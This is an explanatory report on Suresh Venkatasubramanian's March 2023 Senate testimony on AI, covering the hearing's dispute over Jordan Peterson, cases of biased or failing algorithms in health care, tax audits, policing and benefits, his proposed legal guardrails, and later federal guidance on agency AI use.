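# Suresh Venkatasubramanian's Senate testimony on artificial intelligence, March 2023

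## The hearing of 8 March 2023 and its witness

On 8 March 2023 Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, testified about artificial intelligence (AI) to the US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. He told the senators that software which learns from data already shaped decisions about jobs, loans and bail, and that it often failed the people it was used to judge. He asked Congress to pass laws requiring protections, which he called guardrails, in both private business and government. When the chairman raised artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work, Venkatasubramanian said it did not keep him up at night.

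The session ran from 10:00 to 11:30 a.m. in the Dirksen Senate Office Building, with Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, in the chair. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT a little over three months before, and Peters mentioned it in his opening remarks. He hoped the discussion would be the first of several, according to the official record, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery* (2023), he counted a hearing on 16 May as the second of the series. The third came on 14 September, as the committee's *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024) records, and another AI hearing followed on 8 November. Elkind reported in *Senate committee plans series of hearings on AI threats, opportunities* (2023) that Peters meant the series to bring committee members up to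 speed.

The committee's *Committee Membership* describes it as the Senate's chief oversight committee, and its main business is how the government runs. *Full Committee and Subcommittee Jurisdictions for the 119th Congress* reprints the committee's standing rules, which predate the hearing. They direct it to study the efficiency and effectiveness of every federal agency, and they send it bills on the civil service, government information and most of the Department of Homeland Security. The list of bills it handles does not include regulation of private commerce. The committee was therefore well placed to act on Venkatasubramanian's requests about how agencies buy and use AI, a subject Peters had already legislated on, but badly placed to write the rules he wanted for private lenders and employers.

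### The witness

Venkatasubramanian first worked in computational geometry, a mathematical branch of computer science concerned with computing with shapes and distances. His 1999 Stanford doctorate dealt with matching geometric shapes for drug design. He worked at AT&T Labs and then taught at the University of Utah. His research now centres on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people and how to correct decisions that treat some groups worse.

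His profile at Brown University lists a 2017 award for earlier work on privacy and another for a method of auditing "black-box" models, whose inner workings the auditor cannot easily inspect. It also lists his work on research advisory councils for New York City's Failure to Appear Tool, which estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date, and for the First Judicial District of Pennsylvania, which runs Philadelphia's courts. From 2017 to 2021 he was on the board of the American Civil Liberties Union in Utah. When he told the senators that he worried about people going to jail because of a software error, he was talking about a kind of tool he had advised on.

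In 2021 he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, as Assistant Director for Science and Justice. The appointment lasted 15 months and ended on 15 August 2022, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown professor Suresh Venkatasubramanian tackles societal impact of computer science* (2022). He coordinated technology policy across federal agencies, and his team held panels with companies, civil society and community groups. He also helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document published in October 2022 that sets out principles for automated systems affecting the public. He told the senators this at the start of his testimony, so they knew he was partly recommending his own work.

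*Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022), a Brown University interview from the week of the Blueprint's release, gives his reasons for taking up the subject. He had studied these questions for almost a decade, beginning with whether anyone could trust such systems to work as intended. By 2022 he also worried that people were changing their own behaviour to make themselves "machine-readable". He said that a spreadsheet whose score puts someone in detention before trial is as bad as a sophisticated AI system that does the same. That remark helps explain his testimony. He judges systems by what they do to people, so an old statistical formula in a courtroom can worry him more than a new chatbot.

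Back at Brown, he founded the Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination, and Redesign, which he still directs. Brown University's *Suresh Venkatasubramanian* lists him in late 2026 as Dean's Professor of Data Science and Computer Science, with a seminar that autumn called "So you think you want to govern AI?". Data & Society's *Suresh Venkatasubramanian* notes that he has served on the research institute's board since 2022. The institute filed its own statement for the hearing's record.

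Two other witnesses testified alongside him. Alexandra Reeve Givens, president of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit that works on civil liberties online, spoke about AI in hiring, housing, lending and public benefits. Jason Matheny, president of the research organisation RAND, spoke about national security and American competitiveness.

### The dispute over Jordan Peterson

The Republicans had wanted Jordan Peterson, a Canadian psychologist and author with a large conservative following, as a fourth witness. Before testimony began, Peters and Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, argued over why Peterson was absent. Johnson was standing in for Rand Paul of Kentucky, the committee's senior Republican, who had another hearing to attend.

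Johnson complained that the chairman had blocked the minority's witness. He said Paul had asked him to take over only the Thursday before, and that he had moved quickly to find someone qualified. Peterson had written his testimony and agreed to appear by video, which the committee had the equipment for. Johnson said late witnesses were not unusual, since in six years as chairman he had rarely received testimony much more than a day ahead. He said the majority had no business vetting a minority witness, and he called the official reasons a pretext for what he suspected was an ideological objection.

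Peters replied that his staff had begun assembling the hearing a month earlier and had repeatedly asked the Republican side to name a witness. They set a deadline of Thursday but did not receive Peterson's name until 8 p.m. on Friday, two business days before the hearing. Staff from both parties had interviewed each of the other three witnesses, all of whom had travelled to Washington because the committee had returned to in-person testimony well over a year before. Peters said Peterson would have been welcome on the same terms and could come to a later hearing.

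The Daily Wire's *Dems Block Jordan Peterson From Testifying At Senate Hearing* quotes Peterson's own account from social media. He said that he had accepted an invitation to appear virtually, that the remote format was not the real reason for his exclusion, and that a Democratic staff member had accused him of "promoting child abuse". The Daily Wire is a conservative outlet for which Peterson hosts a programme, so it is a sympathetic source. Johnson had hinted at something similar at the hearing, mentioning objections behind the scenes and "some book". Peters did not address that charge in his reply.

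Johnson and Peters agreed on much of this. Johnson conceded that the name came late, and Peters did not deny refusing a video link. They disagreed about motive, on which there is little public evidence. Johnson and Peterson alleged a hidden reason, while the rule Peters cited did apply to the three witnesses at the hearing.

Johnson read parts of Peterson's statement aloud and entered all of it into the record. He then called the chairman's decision unacceptable, "which is why no Republicans will attend this hearing", and left. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the Democrats carried on without them. Johnson accepted the offer of a later date, but Peterson was not among the May witnesses listed in the committee's *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023), and he did not testify in September or November.

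After that exchange no Republican senator questioned the witnesses. The committee's printed record also lists Rick Scott of Florida as present, but contains no remark by him. Five Democrats and Kyrsten Sinema, an Arizona independent, asked all the questions, most of them friendly. No senator pressed Venkatasubramanian on what his rules would cost or whether small firms could comply with them. Peterson might not have either. In his statement he called for a ban on surveillance cameras and said machines should never have the authority to punish people, which is stricter than anything Venkatasubramanian proposed.

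### The written and the oral version

Venkatasubramanian's testimony exists in two versions. He submitted a statement with 36 footnotes, *The Senate Homeland Security and Government Affairs Committee Hearing on AI* (Venkatasubramanian, 2023). Its heading reads "Remarks delivered", but at the hearing he read a much shorter text and then took questions. This report attributes each quotation to either "the written statement", meaning the submitted text, or "the oral testimony", meaning his opening remarks and answers as printed in the official record.

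The written statement and the oral testimony sometimes differ in content as well as length. Most of the documented cases appear only in the written statement, as does a line denying that AI is "about to bring about the downfall of humanity". His remark about AGI appears only in the oral testimony, in answer to a question Peters put to every witness at the end of the morning. The transcript also has errors, such as "effective computing" where the subject is plainly affective computing, the attempt to read people's emotions from their faces and movements.

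### What he meant by machine learning

Both versions explain the technology before they criticise it, and the criticism depends on the explanation. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can follow to get from an input to an output. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the procedure. A bank's programmer might write a rule to refuse any applicant whose debts exceed half their income, and anyone who can read the program can find that rule and challenge it.

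Machine learning gets the rule another way. Suppose the bank has records of 10,000 past loans, each with the borrower's income, debts and years in work, and a note of whether the borrower repaid. These records are the training data. The bank's engineers choose a general form for the rule, for instance a score:

score = a × income + b × debts + c × years in work

They leave the numbers a, b and c open. A learning program starts with arbitrary values, scores the old loans, and measures how far the scores differ from what the borrowers did. It shifts the three numbers a little in whatever direction reduces the difference, and repeats this until further shifts stop helping. The finished formula can then score a new applicant. The engineers normally hold some of the old loans back and test the formula on those, because the bank wants a formula that works for new applicants, and one that fits only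 the loans used to set its numbers is of little use.

Venkatasubramanian calls such systems "algorithms for making algorithms" in both his written statement and his spoken testimony. A learning algorithm produces a second algorithm, the scoring formula, which nobody wrote directly and which is used to make decisions about people. He concludes in both versions that "we don't actually know for sure" (the wording of the written statement) whether these second algorithms work, or why they give the answers they do.

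That conclusion is too broad for the simplest cases. Anyone can read a formula with three numbers and see that debts count against the applicant. But nobody can tell from the formula alone whether it is right, because that depends on the training data. If the bank's old loan officers turned away most applicants from one district, the records contain few loans from there, and the formula is based on little evidence about people from that district. His point about not knowing whether a system works therefore applies to systems of any size, while his point about not knowing how it works applies mainly to large ones.

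The written statement adds some history that he left out of his oral testimony. Machine learning grew partly out of statistics, and many products sold as AI use statistical methods that are decades old, now applied to far more data. Deep learning is a newer branch that rose with cheap computing power and works best with images, sound, video and text. It passes the input through many layers of simple calculations, each using the results of the layer before, and the learning program adjusts the numbers in every layer. "Deep" refers to this design, and he notes in a footnote that it doesn't describe the quality of the results. A large system of this kind can have billions of adjustable numbers, compared with three in the loan formula, and no one can trace a decision through them by eye.

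ChatGPT, the latest in this line, uses a transformer, a deep learning design that Google researchers published in 2017. The written statement explains that a transformer learns to transform inputs and generate new kinds of output, given enormous amounts of data and computing power. More exactly, the model behind ChatGPT learned from a vast body of text to predict which fragment of text comes next. It writes by making that prediction repeatedly, adding each new fragment to what it has already written. OpenAI then trained it further on people's judgements of its answers. The written statement also attributes deepfakes to transformers, though most faked images and videos of the time came from other deep learning designs.

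Venkatasubramanian grouped the chatbot with the loan formula because a learning program produced both from data. He argued that both would therefore be subject to the same kinds of failure and the same kinds of rules.

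## His case that AI systems in use already fail people

Venkatasubramanian started his case with the point that nobody fully knows how a machine-learned rule reaches its answers. When Peters asked what risks follow, Venkatasubramanian said that people who do not know how an algorithm works also do not know when it fails.

His example was software that reads tissue scans for cancer. It might clear a patient who has the disease, or send a healthy patient into harmful treatment. Either way, the doctor sees an answer that looks like a correct one, and reading the program would not expose the mistake. He concluded that people must test these systems before using them and monitor them afterwards. His argument holds even if AI rarely fails, as long as its failures look like successes and the people they hurt cannot easily tell.

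He overstated the problem when he told Peters that "we do not even know how to tell" whether such an algorithm is failing. A hospital can measure the software's error rate without understanding how it works, by comparing its results with biopsies and later illness. The testing he recommends depends on such comparisons. But someone has to make them and decide what to compare, and several of his cases depend on that decision.

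In his written statement, he listed five ways AI systems fail and gave at least one case of each. The evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Delivery vans and exam software

He began with systems that draw wrong conclusions from data. A company, identified in a footnote as Amazon, put AI cameras in its delivery vans to judge how safely people drove. Venkatasubramanian (2023) wrote that the system marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and that they missed bonuses as a result. The camera may have correctly detected that the van was too close to the car ahead, but the system wrongly attributed this to the driver. His source was a 2021 news report, and he gave no figure for how often this happened.

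Other systems fail because customers use them on people unlike those in the data used to build them. He cited remote proctoring software, which monitors people taking exams at home and flags suspicious behaviour. Someone with a disability may need longer breaks, a screen reader or dictation software. A system built with data from few such candidates can wrongly flag those needs as signs of cheating. The National Disabled Law Students Association raised this as a concern in 2020, and he reported it as one. The fault is plausible, but he gave no figures for how often the software flagged disabled candidates.

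### "Bias in, bias out"

Peters asked how bias gets into AI systems. Venkatasubramanian answered "bias in, bias out", machine learning's version of the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". He described a company that trained a program on its own past hiring, which had favoured men. The program picked out candidates who showed signs of being women, such as a degree from Smith College, and "then it started rejecting them".

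Givens (2023), in *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens*, told the same story more cautiously. She named the company as Amazon and said it was still developing the tool, which gave less value to CVs that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports teams, and that it scrapped the project. Her account supports his explanation of how the tool became biased, but does not show that the tool ever rejected a real applicant.

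Peters asked whether larger datasets would help. Venkatasubramanian said that more data with the same biases would make things worse. Suppose a firm's managers hired 20% of well-qualified men and 10% of equally qualified women. A program can estimate those rates roughly from 1,000 past applications and almost exactly from a million, so with more data it copies the managers' preference more faithfully. Extra records reduce random error, but not an error that runs through all of them. Venkatasubramanian recommended examining where the data comes from, how the system is trained and what results it produces in use, and conceded that this would not remove every bias.

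The best study he cited comes from health care. American hospitals use commercial software to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), compared one widely used program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with the patients' medical records. The hospital automatically put forward everyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

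The program did not use race, and it accurately predicted patients' medical costs for the next year. Patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same whatever their race. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Ranking people by cost therefore made Black patients look healthier than they were.

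The bias came from using cost to stand for need, not from errors in the cost records, although Venkatasubramanian filed the case under "faulty data". More data did not remove the bias, which the manufacturer confirmed when it repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. A test of the original program's cost predictions would have found little wrong, so whether required testing catches this kind of bias depends on what is tested.

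Human supervision, another of his remedies, did little here. Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the people enrolled were Black. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have raised that share to 26.9%.

### The tax audits

He also wrote that a system had led the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, to audit Black taxpayers more often than others "for no apparent reason". Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) documented this gap in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, using about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, and they kept this estimate when they published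 the study in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

The researchers traced much of the gap to what the audits target. The gap is widest among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners paid through the tax system. The IRS designed its main programme for auditing them to catch wrongly claimed credits. However, the largest sums of unpaid tax come from claimants who hide business income, and the worst offenders among them are disproportionately not Black. Using nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, the researchers simulated a system designed to find the most unpaid tax from any source. It audited Black claimants at lower rates than other claimants, but each audit would cost the IRS more. The researchers also found signs that the prediction model itself widened the gap.

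Much of this was public before he testified. The abstract that Elzayn and colleagues released in January 2023 listed the pursuit of wrongly claimed credits among the policies that raise Black taxpayers' audit rate. His phrase "no apparent reason" probably came from the New York Times article he cited. The article's opening, quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *Jacob Goldin, Arun Ramesh, Colleagues Conduct Study Finding Algorithmic Discrimination*, reported no "valid reason" for the gap. That wording means the gap is unjustified, whereas his means it is unexplained, which was no longer true by the time he testified.

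### Police patrols and the feedback loop

A system can also produce its own bad data. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police have 60 past records from the first and 40 from the second. Software sends each day's patrol to the district with more records, where it finds five incidents, as it would have in the other district. After 20 days, the records stand at 160 and 40. The first district's share has risen from 60% to 80% although crime has not changed, and no patrol has visited the second district to discover the mistake.

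Venkatasubramanian wrote that an algorithm "used to deploy police" had behaved in this way. One of his two sources was a 2016 study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, which tested an algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime predictions to police forces. Lum's summary, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), explains that they ran the algorithm on the Oakland police's records of drug crime. It would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods, although health surveys and census data suggested that drug use was much more widespread. The study was a simulation, however, and as The Markup (2021) noted, it did not use predictions that PredPol had actually made.

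PredPol objected that it did not predict drug crime. Its spokesman told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that officers can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study examined drug crime because health surveys provide an independent check on it. She argued that records of other crimes also depend on where police look and who calls them.

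His other source, The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), did examine real recommendations. It reports that in Haverhill, Massachusetts, PredPol directed patrols to neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population. PredPol's founders studied Los Angeles and reported that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. That is a fair defence against the charge that the software made policing worse, but it doesn't show that the analysts chose well. The Haverhill figures show where the software sent police, but they are not enough to establish a feedback loop.

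Venkatasubramanian had helped to work out the mathematics years earlier, as a co-author of Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They modelled a gentler system, which divides patrols in proportion to past records instead of sending them all to the leading district. Say districts A and B have nA and nB records, and a patrol finds crime there with probability pA and pB. The chance that the next record comes from A is then

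nA × pA / (nA × pA + nB × pB)

If the records reflected crime alone, the chance would be pA / (pA + pB), but the old counts distort it. When crime is equal in the two districts, the outcome depends on the starting counts. If those are 60 and 40, the first district's long-run share varies by chance but will probably end up near 60%, and the system never detects that crime is equal.

Small differences in crime rates between areas make the problem worse. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, a proportionate split would give B about 52% of patrols. But the odds that a new record comes from B are always 1.1 times the ratio of B's existing records to A's, so B's share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share of patrols approaches 100% in the long run.

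Their correction is to discard some records. If patrols go to A 90% of the time, the system discards 90% of the incidents they discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in B. If crime is equal in the two areas, both then supply records at the same rate, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In a simulation of the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded crime, the uncorrected model eventually sent every patrol to one of them, although the estimated crime rates justified sending only 56.7% there. The corrected model settled close to that figure. Including crimes that residents report weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it.

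The proof and the correction both assume that discovered and reported crime track real crime in each area. The co-authors warned that the correction might fail if this assumption was wrong, and Lum had named uneven reporting as one reason to distrust police records.

### Benefits cut without explanation

Venkatasubramanian illustrated his last kind of failure, opacity, with a case from Idaho. A system that awarded benefits changed its criteria without anyone outside noticing, and people lost benefits because of data-entry errors and other flaws. The flaws came to light only after someone demanded and got an explanation of the system. Givens added that her organisation had reviewed court rulings in Idaho, Arkansas, Oregon and West Virginia on software that allotted home care to disabled people. It found that the programmes had violated people's right to due process through errors in the tools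 and a lack of explanation and human review.

Unlike the cancer scan, the Idaho system was opaque because officials had not disclosed how it worked. Someone could explain it when pressed. A law can fix this kind of opacity by requiring disclosure, but no law can make a network with billions of adjustable numbers easy to understand.

Givens also described the largest case raised that morning. From 2013 to 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS wrongly labelled between 20,000 and 40,000 people's unemployment claims as fraudulent. The state seized wages and bank funds, and some people went bankrupt. After seven years of litigation, Michigan announced a $20 million settlement. Givens attributed the errors partly to faulty links between databases, which can occur in software that doesn't use machine learning. MiDAS therefore strongly supports Venkatasubramanian's claim that automated decisions already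 hurt people, but offers weaker support for his claim that machine learning is what makes them dangerous.

### Reading emotions

When Peters asked about affective computing, software meant to read people's emotions, Venkatasubramanian said there is "no underlying science" behind it and that most claims about it are "completely bogus".

The standard scientific review, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues in 2019, is milder. It examined whether faces reveal six common emotions, including anger, fear and happiness. The review found that people do smile when happy or scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions vary greatly between cultures and situations, and one expression can go with several emotions. A scowl may mean only that someone is concentrating. The claim of "no underlying science" therefore goes too far, but faces don't carry enough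 information for software to tell an employer what a particular worker feels.

Givens described a related product that infers personality. A journalist testing an automated English-language job interview answered in German, and the software still rated her a 73% match for the job. A psychologist working with the company explained that the software had drawn personality traits from her voice.

The European Union later acted on similar doubts. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from faces, voices or other bodily data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban is narrower than his dismissal of the whole field.

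### Snake oil, and algorithms that work "all too well"

He relied on other researchers for his broadest claim. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had said in a 2019 talk that "much of what's being sold today as AI is snake oil". But Narayanan also listed medical diagnosis from scans among the areas of genuine, rapid progress, and was most critical of attempts to predict social outcomes, such as who will reoffend or do well in a job. That criticism applies to most of Venkatasubramanian's worries about courts and employers, but not to his cancer example.

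He also cited *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), in which Deb Raji, Lizzie Kumar, Aaron Horowitz and Andrew Selbst argued that deployed AI systems "often do not work". They objected that debates about whether a system is ethical tend to assume that it works, when people should establish that first. They supported this with case studies of failure, which show how systems go wrong but not how often, because nobody collected the successes alongside them. Venkatasubramanian's own list has the same limitation. He wrote that advocates, journalists and researchers had uncovered all his examples. Without routine testing and reporting, no better count is available.

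Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, responded to the phrase "snake oil" by saying he was less worried about algorithms that fail than about those that work "all too well". A recommendation system may harm a child by working as its owner intends, identifying what interests the child and continuing to supply more of it.

Venkatasubramanian said he was no expert on children's safety online and called for the same transparency, independent review and monitoring he wanted in other areas. He added that companies often use algorithms to hold people's attention or sell advertisements without asking what else those algorithms do. This answer differs somewhat from his opening argument, since a company can understand its system perfectly and still choose a harmful goal for it. It also fits his two best-documented cases better than "snake oil" does, because the hospital software predicted costs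 accurately and the IRS chose to look for wrongly claimed credits.

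## The rules he asked Congress to pass, and what became of them

Venkatasubramanian proposed the same remedy for all these failures, whether a system made mistakes or pursued a harmful goal efficiently. He compared AI with drugs, cars and planes, which benefit people but still need guardrails. His written statement lists six protections for Congress to put into law:

1. Independent testing. Systems undergo tests for safety, effectiveness, discrimination and other effects before use, after launch and regularly from then on.
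2. Clear responsibility. Particular people have the duty and the authority to oversee each system.
3. Stated harms. Whoever uses a system sets out its risks in that setting and how to reduce them.
4. Notice and explanation. People can tell when an algorithm is in use and why it led to a particular decision.
5. Human alternatives and recourse. Where reasonable, people can choose a human process, and they can reach a person when the system fails.
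6. Mandated reporting on all of this.

Venkatasubramanian illustrated the fifth protection with a recent case. People seeking government benefits had to prove their identity through a company's system that relied partly on facial recognition. The system failed, especially for people with darker skin, and some applicants spent hours on hold because they had no other way to verify their identity. He also wrote that the first three protections would be impossible without the fourth.

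He drew the list from three existing frameworks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 to help organisations estimate and manage risks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had published an accountability framework for agencies in 2021. The third was the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.

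The Blueprint's five principles are safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives. It treats responsibility and reporting as practices that support these principles. The main difference is that the Blueprint would protect privacy by limiting data collection to what is strictly necessary, while the six written protections don't mention personal data.

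In his oral testimony he put privacy back, saying systems should be "limited and careful" with personal data. His spoken list follows the Blueprint's five principles in order and then adds reporting. But it is weaker on testing than the written statement, where he called for independent tests. In the spoken version he called for tests and for reports that outsiders can examine, so a company could test its own product.

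None of the three frameworks was binding on companies. JD Supra's *White House Publishes Blueprint for AI* notes that the Blueprint was not even government policy. Venkatasubramanian therefore above all asked Congress for binding law that covered companies as well as government wherever AI affects people. He credited Congress with four recent AI laws, but these dealt mainly with research, federal staff and agencies' own use of AI. He also cited a February 2023 executive order that told agencies to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

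### How an agency would buy a fraud detector

Peters asked him what a truly accountable AI system would look like in a federal agency. He answered by describing a purchase from start to finish. Suppose the agency wants software to detect fraudulent benefit claims. It receives 10,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, and the software catches 95% of the fraud but wrongly flags 5% of honest claims:

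fraudulent claims flagged = 100 × 0.95 = 95

honest claims flagged = 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

honest share of flagged claims = 495 / (95 + 495) = 84%

The vendor could truthfully say that the software judges 95% of claims correctly. But about five out of six people it flags are honest, because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1.

Venkatasubramanian's agency would begin by consulting advocates, community groups and others with a stake in the system. They could not work out in advance that 84% of the flagged claims would be honest, but a legal aid lawyer would ask whether payments stop as soon as the software flags a claim. The agency would then specify one task for the software and rule out others. Investigators who check each flagged claim before anything happens to the claimant can find 95% of the fraud by examining 590 claims instead of 10,000. But if the software stops payments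 by itself, it cuts off 495 honest people.

Next, the agency would require evidence that the software works for that task. This step should reveal the problem, but only if the test resembles the agency's real caseload. If a vendor tested the software on 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 honest claims, the software would flag 950 of the fraudulent claims and 50 of the honest ones. The vendor could then report that 95% of flagged claims were fraudulent, even though the software's error rates would be the same as on the real caseload.

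The agency would also want evidence, where appropriate, that the vendor had looked for disparities between groups and reduced them. The 5% error rate could be an average of 4% for four-fifths of honest claimants and 9% for the other fifth.

Once the software was in use, agency experts would supervise it. They would soon notice that most flagged claims were honest, if they investigated the claims instead of just accepting the software's answer. The agency would also re-evaluate the software regularly. If fraud fell to 0.5% of claims, 91% of flagged claims would be honest even though the software had not changed. The vendor would have to supply tools for explaining the results. Strict limits on sharing people's data with the vendor would protect privacy but would not reduce false accusations.

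His description has no step for telling claimants that software flagged them or for letting them appeal, although his written list covers both. Those safeguards matter most when all the earlier steps have failed, as they did in Michigan.

### Who would enforce the rules

For companies, he chose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, which had just created an Office of Technology. He said it would need more resources. For government, he chose the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, and the National AI Initiative Office, which Congress had created to coordinate federal AI work.

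Both choices have weaknesses. The FTC has no authority over banks, so another regulator would have to deal with a bank's loan formula. OMB and the AI office both answer to the president, so a new administration can rewrite their rules.

Asked for an agency that already used AI responsibly, he named the Department of Health and Human Services. He praised its inventory of AI uses and its work on a rule under Section 1557, the part of the Affordable Care Act that bans discrimination in health programmes. The department completed the rule in 2024. It requires hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by software used in decisions about patient care. The rule comes close to the binding duty on private users of AI that he wanted from Congress, but it covers only health care.

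He also wanted Congress to fund research that combines computer science with the study of society, and to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technology until Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

Kyrsten Sinema asked whether American values could be an advantage in competition with China. He agreed, but said the United States was not leading. He said the European Union, which was then drafting its AI Act, was adopting responsible practices "developed here in the United States".

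### The case against broad preventive rules

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw Europe as a warning. In *Statement for the Record on “Artificial Intelligence”*, Thierer (2023) told the committee that European data rules had left the continent with few technology firms of its own. He noted that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies by market value were American, and credited this partly to a policy that let entrepreneurs try new ideas without first seeking permission.

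Thierer wanted policy to judge algorithms by how they perform rather than how they are designed. He argued that requiring companies to make AI perfectly transparent or explainable before launch would hold back innovation through delays and paperwork. He wanted government to use existing laws before adding new ones and to help companies and other groups agree on good practice. He praised the NIST framework for its flexibility, whereas Venkatasubramanian wanted to turn its ideas into law.

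Venkatasubramanian and Thierer were closer on testing than this suggests. Measuring how many honest claimants a fraud detector flags judges its performance, not its design. But they disagreed about timing. Venkatasubramanian wanted the measurement done before anyone lost a benefit, while Thierer feared the effect of such requirements on products not yet on the market. Thierer's comparison with Europe does not settle this disagreement, because he also credited American success to universities, skilled immigrants and investors, and the comparison cannot show how much regulation contributed.

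Federal law already bans discrimination in employment, housing and credit, whether a person or a program makes the decision, and lenders must tell rejected applicants why. Some of these laws also cover neutral-looking rules that harm one group without good reason, which lawyers call disparate impact. But a rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved, and Givens told senators that regulators often don't know either, according to Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee records. Discrimination law also does little for a delivery driver wrongly blamed by a camera that makes the same mistake about everyone. In April 2025, Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, which weakened the protection best suited to biased software.

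Cost is a better objection, especially for small firms. If testing a system costs $100,000, a lender with a million applications pays 10 cents per application, while one with 2,000 pays $50. Fixed duties can therefore favour the largest companies. The Blueprint partly answers this by saying that safeguards should be proportionate to the possible harm, but Venkatasubramanian gave the senators no cost estimate and no threshold for small firms.

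Companies also object to differing state rules, because a firm that operates nationally may have to prepare different assessments and notices for each state. That is a good argument against leaving the subject to the states, but not against his proposal, since a single federal law could replace the state rules.

### Two sets of rules for federal agencies

Rules for government agencies came first because a 2020 law already required OMB to issue guidance on their use of AI. Givens urged the senators to make sure it did so promptly. OMB's director, Young (2024), issued the guidance in March 2024 as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. After the change of president, her successor, Vought (2025), replaced it in April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, telling agencies to adopt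 AI faster but keeping many of the safeguards.

| His protection | Young's guidance, 2024 | Vought's guidance, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Tests in realistic conditions, evaluation by people who did not develop the system, and new tests at least yearly | Tests before use and continued monitoring; someone not involved in development reviews the impact assessment |
| Clear responsibility | A chief AI officer at each agency | Kept; an official must also sign to accept the risk |
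| Stated harms | Impact assessment, with tests for disparities between groups | Impact assessment that covers unlawful discrimination, with no separate disparity test |
| Notice and explanation | Public notice, and notice to people whom a decision harms | Public inventory of uses, with no separate duty to notify individuals |
| Human recourse | Human review, appeals and a way to opt out | Human review and appeals, with no opt-out |
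| Reporting | Yearly public inventory and published summaries of waivers | Kept |

An analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, called Vought's guidance a "refinement" of Young's. That is fair for testing and oversight, but less so for the treatment of people affected by AI decisions. Young's guidance required agencies to tell people about certain decisions, such as when a transaction was deemed fraudulent, rightly or wrongly. Under Vought's, people whom a fraud detector flags can appeal, but the agency has no separate duty to tell them that AI was involved.

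Both versions let an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard that would seriously impede critical operations. Both apply their safeguards only where the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision, so an agency might avoid them by arguing that a caseworker, not the fraud detector, makes the final decision. The Blueprint has no such condition and covers any automated system, however simple, that could meaningfully affect people's rights or access to services. Vought's guidance excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so it would not cover an automated benefits system of that kind even if the system wrongly accused thousands.

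Enforcement inside government is also uncertain. Data & Society, an advocacy institute whose board includes Venkatasubramanian, alleged in *Our Statement to the House Oversight Committee* that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting body, had broken federal law by accessing sensitive government data.

The change between the two versions supports his view that protections need a basis in law. Vought's guidance cites the 2020 act as the reason OMB had to issue it, so the new administration could rewrite the rules but not simply abolish them. But the act left most of the content to OMB, so a new director could remove individual notice and the opt-out without asking Congress.

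### The fight over state laws

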